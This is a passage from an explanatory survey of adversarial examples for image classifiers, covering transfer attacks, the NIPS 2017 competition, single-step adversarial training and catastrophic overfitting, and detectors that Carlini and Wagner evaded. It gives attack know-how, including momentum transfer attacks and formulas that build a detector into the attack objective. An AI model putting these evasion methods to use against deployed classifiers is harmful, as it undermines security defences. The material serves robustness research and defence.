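Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 16 levels. With Inception v3 as the source, the success rates were:

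| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, trained on transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Iterative, 10 steps | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, transfer from the ordinary iterative attack gradually fell, while transfer from the momentum attack stayed high. Momentum also made successive steps point in more similar directions. Dong and colleagues think this steadiness helps the attack get past local maxima of the loss that are specific to the source model. They also offer a simpler explanation, that steadier steps cancel each other less, so the total change has a larger L2 norm within the same L∞ budget. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

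They then combined momentum with several source networks, averaging the networks' logits instead of their probabilities. When they attacked three networks and tested the resulting examples on Inception v3, averaging logits succeeded on 87.9% of them, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses. Against three networks trained on transferred examples, momentum with six source networks succeeded on 23.3% to 40.3% of images, about twice as often as the ordinary iterative attack. Two of the six source networks had been trained with the same defence as the target, which probably made the attack easier.

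### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers at Google Brain organised a competition in 2017 in which attackers could neither see nor query the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Each team submitted a program, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images resembling ImageNet's. For each batch of 100 images, they chose an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels at random and gave each attack 500 seconds.

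| Track | Final entries | Winner's average score | Winner's worst score | Best baseline's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 11.8% | 77.3% |

A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks, using momentum in the two attack tracks and the denoiser from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) in the defence track. The defence score is an average over all submitted attacks, many of them weak. The most effective attack, whose makers had never seen the winning defence, reduced that defence's accuracy to 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy of any entry was 53.6%, for a defence that ranked 24th.

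The targeted results are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. The winners wrote that they had seen no transfer in targeted attacks, so they attacked several commonly used networks. Their 40.2% probably reflects how many defences used those networks, since the organisers had chosen a task for which teams could reuse existing classifiers. Some untargeted attacks may have succeeded for the same reason.

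*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) repeated the momentum attack on six of the competition's top defences and baselines. The attack succeeded on 66.4% of images on average, with rates from 14.9% to 98.7% across the six. Randomly varying the image during the attack raised the average to 73.0%. Attackers have since tried many other ways to improve transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, cites attacks that allow for shifts of the image, alter its low frequencies, or match the statistics of a network's internal features.

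### Shared linear behaviour

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images. This would make transfer hard to explain, because two networks would need pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions, so an attack needs only a direction that agrees roughly with the gradient and a large enough step. They argued that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, so one direction works on many of them.

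Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear account by comparing wrong answers. They made adversarial examples for an MNIST network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near learned centres and is far from linear. When the source network and the model being tested were both wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong digit as the source 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network 54.3%. The gap supports the linear account. But 54.3% is far above the 11% expected from a random choice among nine wrong digits. The researchers attribute this to a linear component in the radial basis function network. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so most classifiers confuse them.

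Liu and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this account on ImageNet. The gradients of their five networks were almost orthogonal to one another. Yet when they plotted the networks' predictions around one image, along VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, the class boundaries lay close together. Two networks can therefore have very different gradients at an image while their predictions change in nearly the same places.

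The same plots suggest why untargeted examples transfer and targeted ones do not. As the image of an anemone fish was moved along the gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as an orange. Each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane, so a label chosen in advance was unlikely to appear. VGG-16 also had a small region of wrong labels near the original image that the other networks lacked, and an attack that stops in such a region fools only VGG-16.

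### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured how broad these regions are by counting adversarial directions at right angles to one another. Suppose g is the step of length 1 that raises the loss most, and a fraction α of that rise is enough to change the label. To a first approximation, any step of length 1 then changes the label if its component along g is at least α. The squares of g's components along k perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so kα² ≤ 1, and k is at most 1/α². If a fifth of the steepest rise is enough, there can be up to 25 such directions.

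Using this construction with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled one fully connected MNIST network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second. Random combinations of these directions, scaled to the full budget, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, an average of only 15.18 directions fooled the first, and 2.24 of those also fooled the second. The paper's main figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore comes from the simpler pair of networks. The budget is also large, since Carlini and Wagner's attack reached random target classes on MNIST with an average L2 change of 1.76.

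The researchers also measured how far an image can move in a given direction before each model changes its answer. The two models' boundaries were usually closer to each other than to the image in adversarial, random and class-to-class directions. For one pair of neural networks, the first boundary lay 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, with an average gap of 0.32 between the boundaries. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. An attack would need a change of roughly 2.27 to cross both boundaries, well within the budget of 5. This small shift in the boundary is consistent with gradient masking.

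Nearby decision boundaries explain why adversarial examples transfer, but not why different models' boundaries are so close together. For simple tasks, the data partly explain this. Tramèr and colleagues moved images of 3s and 7s towards the other class along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. With an L2 change of 4, this attack lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic classifier's from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy was still 76%. Any accurate simple model must use the direction between the classes, but a convolutional network depends on it less.

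### A task on which transfer fails

These results suggest that adversarial examples always transfer between accurate models if neither is robust. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this for models whose internal features largely preserve the direction between the class averages. For telling 3s from 7s, their result covers every accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers.

They then built a task that breaks the rule. They altered two pixels at the centre of each digit, allowing negative values, so that the pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore always identifies the class. A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels and learns to rely on this product, but a linear classifier cannot use it and still relies on the digit's shape.

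Before this change, adversarial examples with an L2 size of 4 transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both classifiers were still easy to fool, but each required a different perturbation. Ordinary gradient-based examples fooled the linear classifier, and reversing the sign of the two pixels' product fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes this as flipping the sign of both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged, so only one can have flipped.) Neither perturbation fooled the other classifier, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

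The task is artificial, but it shows that transfer can fail even when both models are vulnerable. A defence that passes Carlini and Wagner's transfer test may therefore still have adversarial examples of its own. Blocking transfer from independently trained models also does not stop an attacker who can query the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that a close enough copy of the target would reproduce its weaknesses.

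### Shared features and aligned gradients

The two central pixels are an extreme case of a pattern that predicts the label but means nothing to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that real images contain many such patterns, called non-robust features because small changes can reverse them. It supports this by showing that features extracted from adversarial examples are enough on their own for useful classification. This could explain transfer. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks can learn the same ones, and a change that reverses a pattern will mislead every network that learned it.

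Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how useful these features are. They found that the features help networks trained on labelled images but are of little use to contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models, which learn without labels. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their result narrows the explanation but does not refute it for the experiments above, in which all the networks learned from labelled images. It also suggests that transfer should be weaker between models trained in very different ways.

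*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) looks for quantities that predict transfer between two models. One is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients. In tests on MNIST 8s and 9s, pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar adversarial changes. Another is the target's complexity, which affects the size of its input gradients. Simple targets needed larger changes to fool them than complex ones did.

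A short calculation shows why both matter. If the attacker takes a step of L2 length ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by roughly:

ε · cos θ · ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂

where J is the target's loss. With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker needs ten times the budget of someone who has the target's own gradient. This may help to explain the ImageNet results. In a space of about 150,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even gradients that look almost orthogonal can agree enough for a large step to transfer. Liu and colleagues' transferable examples were indeed more than ten times the size of those that fooled a single network.

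The calculation holds only near the original image, and it fails for targets with masked gradients. A distilled network's gradient often rounds to zero, so the formula predicts that no attack will transfer to it, yet Carlini and Wagner's examples transferred every time at κ = 40. Masking can make the predicted transfer low even when attacks do transfer, so an evaluator has to run the transfer attack to find out whether it works.

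## Single-step adversarial training and misleading gradients

Adversarial examples made on other models also exposed a flaw in adversarial training, the most direct defence. Making the training examples with many gradient steps multiplies the computation, so the first large experiments used a single step. The resulting networks resisted single-step attacks well, but partly because training had distorted the gradient those attacks rely on.

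### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this training in 2014, in the paper that introduced FGSM. Their training loss gives equal weight to an image and its FGSM version:

½ · J(x, y) + ½ · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, adversarial training lowered the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher. Adversarial training also lowered a larger network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78%.

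FGSM examples made on the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made on the new network itself. A direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, so this result was an early hint of the problems found later.

In November 2016 Kurakin and colleagues scaled single-step adversarial training up to ImageNet, using an Inception v3 network. Half the images in each batch of 32 were adversarial. Networks trained with a single perturbation size ε resisted only perturbations of that size, so the researchers drew a new ε of up to 16 brightness levels for each image. They mostly used the targeted form of FGSM, aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

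The table gives accuracy on the validation images, with ε = 16 for the attacks:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training almost removed the effect of the single-step attack but did practically nothing against the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, without success, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. They expected their network to have some indirect protection against black-box attackers because iterative examples rarely fooled a second network.

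### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with plain FGSM instead, the network was more accurate on FGSM images at ε = 8 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). They called this label leaking. The network recovers the correct label from the perturbation, as the MNIST network did on a few images.

The earlier four-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) shows how. FGSM shifts every "yes" input by ε in the directions (−, +, −, +) and every "no" input in the opposite directions. A more flexible model could learn to detect the first pattern and answer "yes" whenever it appears. If this model would wrongly answer "no" to an unaltered "yes" input, FGSM would still add the "yes" pattern, because it uses the true label, and the model would then correctly answer "yes".

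A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so the pattern is less uniform, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single-step perturbation is predictable enough for a network to recognise. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose output varies more.

They fixed this by keeping the true label out of the attack. For testing, they recommend replacing it with the label the model predicts. In the example, the perturbation would carry the "no" pattern and give no information about the correct answer. For training, they recommend a step towards the least likely class or a random one. Predicted labels worked poorly in training. The resulting network had 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training and 76.2% with the least likely class.

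Even with the fix, accuracy rose from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8 when the researchers used the least likely class for both training and testing. This looks wrong, because true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε increases. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking in attacks that never used the true label. It suggests that a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss in such networks. Leaking also does not always occur when an attack uses the true label. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) found that plain FGSM did more damage than the targeted variants, even to networks trained on FGSM examples, so its training method continued to use FGSM.

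### The degenerate solution

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the training objective. Adversarial training is meant to find weights θ that keep the loss low for the worst change within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max J_θ(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Single-step training replaces the maximum with the loss at the FGSM example:

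minimise over θ the average of J_θ(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ_θ(x, y)), y)

In the second objective, the weights also determine the perturbation, through the gradient inside the sign function. This creates two ways to make the objective small. The network can classify every image within the budget correctly, which is the intended solution. Or its loss surface can bend near each training image so that the gradient leads to a harmless change, while much worse changes remain:

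J_θ(x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max J_θ(x + δ, y)

Tramèr and colleagues call this the degenerate minimum. It needs a flexible model, since for a linear classifier FGSM always finds the worst change.

For example, take an image with one pixel and measure the change δ in multiples of the budget, so that δ runs from −1 to 1. Let the loss be 0.01 + 0.1δ + δ² − δ³. The slope at δ = 0 is 0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.11. At δ = −1 the loss is 1.91. The training objective includes only the 0.11, so training on this image changes the network very little.

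Tramèr and colleagues looked for this bending in Kurakin and colleagues' network and in an Inception-ResNet v2 trained the same way. On an ordinary Inception v3, a single step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained one. (They write that the single step gets "within 19%" of the best loss, but their conclusions make sense only if the figure is a ratio.) The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient had become misleading rather than small, since its average length grew from 0.10 to 0.17.

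The attack also produced generally weaker examples when run on an adversarially trained network. Examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave an ordinary Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary Inception v3. Both adversarially trained networks were trained on examples made by stepping towards the least likely class, which is the fix for label leaking, so that fix does not prevent this problem.

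The argument shows that the degenerate solution exists, but doesn't explain why training reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Gradient descent therefore treats each perturbation as fixed and ignores how the attack will change with the weights, so the training step does not directly push the model towards misleading gradients.

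### Transferred examples and a random first step

If the loss surface is bent only close to the image, an attacker can get past the bend by starting somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues did this with R+FGSM, which spends part of the budget on a random step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′J(x′, y))

The noise is Gaussian, and α is half of ε. In the one-pixel example, a random half step to the left leads to δ = −0.5, where the slope is −1.65. The second half step therefore continues left to δ = −1, where the loss is high. If the random step goes right, the attack ends at the same point as FGSM.

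The table shows error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16, which include images that a network misclassified before the attack. All the attacks target the least likely class.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
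| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

Examples transferred from Inception v4 did more damage to both adversarially trained networks than single-step attacks computed on the networks themselves. The substitute attacks of 2016 had already revealed the same weakness on MNIST. Single-step examples do transfer between networks, so adversarial training did not give the indirect protection against black-box attacks that had been hoped for. It still helped somewhat, since the transferred examples did more damage to the ordinary networks.

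On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by one gradient step was a stronger attack than two gradient steps. The gradient at the original image was therefore a worse direction for the first step than a random one. On Inception-ResNet v2, two gradient steps still worked better.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution depends on the network's influence over its own training examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that influence with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the examples from other networks with fixed weights. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones as the source. Training cannot weaken the examples from a fixed network, so the current network has to learn to classify them.

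To test the method, they transferred five kinds of attack from three networks that had played no part in training, and from all three combined. The highest error rates were:

| Training | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 44.4% |
| Single-step adversarial | 40.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial, two fixed networks | 34.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 had an error rate of 20.2% on clean images, so the worst of these attacks raised the error rate by less than 7 percentage points. Gradients also became more informative. A single step on the Inception v3 reached 13% of the best loss found, up from 7%, and two gradient steps again beat the attack with a random start.

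The paper claims robustness only against black-box attacks. By its theorem, a network that resists its training attacks has a bounded error on a future transfer attack, as long as that attack is not much stronger on average. Nobody can check this condition in advance. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack, published later in 2017, fooled similar networks on up to 40% of images.

Results from the NIPS 2017 competition were similar. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Its makers then published it, which let the other teams attack it directly. The organisers used it as one of their baselines in the final round, and none of those baselines averaged above 77.3%. Many teams built defences on it, including one that randomly altered each image before passing it to the network and had the best worst-case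 accuracy of any entry.

White-box attacks remained effective. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative and random-start attacks caused about as many errors as after ordinary single-step adversarial training. They add that an attacker who can query the network's probabilities could estimate its gradient and then use R+FGSM.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on R+FGSM examples did not work either. A network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way on MNIST correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples from 20 steps of PGD.

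Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got a similar method to work by changing two details. They started from a uniformly random point within the budget and took a larger gradient step, clipping the result back to the budget. Over ten runs on MNIST, R+FGSM training gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The new version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than 1 point.

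On CIFAR-10 they tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts, at ε = 8/255:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
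| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best single-step version took 12 minutes to train, and the PGD version took 69. The two zeros come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, a fairly robust network loses all its resistance to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data) but still resists FGSM. Stopping early preserves some robustness but greatly reduces clean accuracy.

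*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The degenerate solution described in 2017 can thus appear suddenly in a network that had been learning the intended one.

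The same collapse occurred even in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that plain FGSM training fails because it changes every pixel by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on the values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after increasing every pixel's change to the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, the same as with ordinary PGD examples, so the missing intermediate values cannot be the cause.

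They argued instead that a random start shortens the perturbation, because the gradient step sometimes undoes part of the random one and clipping removes any excess. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a step of size α and an image with d inputs, the typical L2 length is:

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start, ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the typical perturbation is about 7.1/255 per input coordinate. When both methods used early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. A random start raised the largest perturbation budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

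Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because N-FGSM, one of the standard remedies, makes longer changes than plain FGSM. *SORA* (2026) describes this later method, which uses stronger noise and leaves out the clipping. Without clipping, even noise of up to ε followed by a step of ε gives a typical change of 1.15ε per input.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point x + η disagree:

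1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + η, y))

This makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone. In their experiments, it prevented the collapse at budgets of up to 32/255. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that all three of their GradAlign runs collapsed at 16/255, so whether GradAlign works probably depends on other training settings.

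### Explanations and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to give a certain answer whenever a hidden trigger appears in the image. Here the trigger would be a pattern in the FGSM perturbation that identifies the correct class, an idea close to label leaking. On CIFAR-100, one collapsed network classified 47.4% of FGSM images correctly but only 39.4% of clean ones.

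They tested the idea by discouraging the perturbations for each class from resembling that class's average perturbation, and the collapse did not occur. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because other changes to the perturbations also prevent the collapse. Some of their measurements fit the explanation less well. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in their plots, so any shared class pattern must be faint. They also found unusually large or small weights in collapsed networks. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs stable at 16/255, with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

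Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examines how training reaches the degenerate solution, a question left open in 2017. Pan trained networks with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of past weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD.

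Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. On this account, the weights drift to the degenerate solution without training pushing them there, and the loss is too flat to push them back. Weak attacks do not reveal the change. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

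The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on a validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a training loss that keeps the logits of clean and adversarial images close. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, though only one of those four triggered a reset. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

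The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. His account weakens the general explanation, because the checkpoint measurements come from plain FGSM training, and a persistent bias suggests that something does push the weights.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, using each run's best checkpoint on validation images. Pan took the figures from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), except those for the new method. LIET is a 2025 method that tries to prevent the collapse by eliminating label information.

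| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The best single-step methods now match multi-step training with about half the computation. Pan's lead on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet comes from the training loss, since no run on either dataset triggered a reset. The reset also relies on validation accuracy to detect a collapse, which can miss one. In one run without the reset, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

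## Detectors and the attack objectives that include them

By early 2017 no defence could reliably make a network classify adversarial examples correctly. Several groups turned to the seemingly easier task of recognising such inputs and refusing to classify them. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) gave practical reasons for this approach. A drone that detects an attack can return to its base, and the operator of an online classifier can block a client who sends suspicious images. The operator may notice failed attempts before one succeeds.

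### What the detectors measure

Many early detectors were classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial images. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues, in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), froze a classifier's weights and attached a small detector network to one of its inner layers. Wiyatno and colleagues note that a detector trained on perturbations of one size can miss those of another, especially smaller ones.

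Other detectors use statistical differences between adversarial and ordinary images. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes images by a set of directions, ranked by how much the images vary along each. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) that adversarial images have abnormal weight on the low-ranked directions. Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to a network's hidden layers, and Bhagoji and colleagues trained a classifier on only the top-ranked components. Grosse and colleagues also compared whole sets of images using the maximum mean discrepancy, a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

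Feinman and colleagues proposed two detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). One estimates how densely training images surround an input in the network's last hidden layer, and flags inputs in sparse regions. The other leaves dropout on, runs the network many times on the same input and flags the input if the outputs vary too much.

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, detects adversarial examples by comparing the network's output on an image with its output on simplified, or "squeezed", versions. One squeezer rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels. With only two levels, raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect, because both values round to 0. Another squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Xin Li and Fuxin Li only blurred each image before classifying it.

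The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. If a two-class network outputs 0.05 and 0.95 for the image but 0.90 and 0.10 for the squeezed version, the score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. Xu and colleagues took the highest score from several squeezers and aimed for a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary images would exceed. Against attacks that were not designed to evade it, their detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. It did worst on FGSM, the simplest attack, catching only 20.8% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, perhaps because FGSM makes larger changes than the other attacks.

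### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. These were all the detectors described above except feature squeezing. They considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's weights and tries to fool both models at once.
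- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its weights or exact training data. This attacker trains a copy and relies on transfer.

All three used the L2 attack of 2016 with its logit margin, and every attack was targeted.

### Adding the detector to the objective

For a detector that is itself a network, Carlini and Wagner merged the two models into one classifier G with an extra class. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and let D(x) be the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the image:

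G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class

The extra class gets the largest score when D(x) is positive, and the classifier's own choice gets it when D(x) is negative. An attack that makes G output the target class therefore both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

For example, an attacker may want a two-class classifier to choose class 2. The margin in the table is the largest other score minus the score for class 2, and the attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

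| Image | Classifier's logits | Detector's logit | Scores of G | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 2 | −1.5 | 6, 2, −3 | 4 |
| Ordinary adversarial example | 3, 4 | 0.5 | 3, 4, 6 | 2 |
| Evasive adversarial example | 3, 5 | −0.2 | 3, 5, 4 | −1 |

An attack on the classifier alone would stop at the second image even though the detector flags it, but the attack on G continues because the extra class still has the highest score. Carlini and Wagner kept this formula mostly linear so that one value of c suits the whole search, as with the logit margin. The formula works only if the largest logit is positive. If that logit were −2 and the detector's were 0.5, the extra class would score −3 and G would treat a flagged image as accepted.

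The density detector entered the attack as an additional loss term instead. Its score is:

KDE(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²) over the training images s of the predicted class

Here h is the output of the last hidden layer and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give distant images the most influence.) The attack becomes:

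minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0))

where ℓ is the logit margin and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. If m is 4 and the density at x′ is 0.001, then −log KDE is 6.9 and the penalty is 2.9. The penalty disappears once the density reaches 0.018, which makes x′ look at least as ordinary as half the training images. Carlini and Wagner ran the usual attack first and then started from its result to remove the penalty.

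### Results for the ten detectors

The table shows how well each detector did against the zero-knowledge attacker, and how much the perfect-knowledge attacker had to change the image compared with an attack on an undefended network.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Mean L2 distance for an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | caught 98.5% on MNIST | 2.05 → 2.26 on MNIST |
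| Separate network (Gong) | caught 98% on MNIST | 2.05 → 2.31 on MNIST |
| Network on an inner layer (Metzen) | caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| PCA of the image (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | evaded, no distance given |
| Classifier on top components (Bhagoji) | not reported | shorter than for almost any ordinary convolutional network |
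| PCA of hidden layers (Li and Li) | first stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | no further attack needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Grosse) | found no difference | no further attack needed |
| Density (Feinman) | worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout (Feinman) | caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST, about five times as far on CIFAR-10 |
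| Blur (Li and Li) | removed 80% of low-confidence examples | no increase |

The detectors based on neural networks recognised the attacks they had trained on but added little protection against an attacker who knew about the detectors. The distance of 0.227 for Metzen and colleagues' detector corresponds to a typical change of about one brightness level in each number that makes up the image. Wiyatno and colleagues report that Metzen and colleagues also trained their detector on examples designed to fool it. Carlini and Wagner describe only the simpler training, so their result may not apply to this hardened version.

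The PCA result came from the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always zero and make up most of the low-ranked components. An ordinary attack changes these pixels slightly, which makes it detectable, but an attacker can avoid changing them. CIFAR-10 has no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images there.

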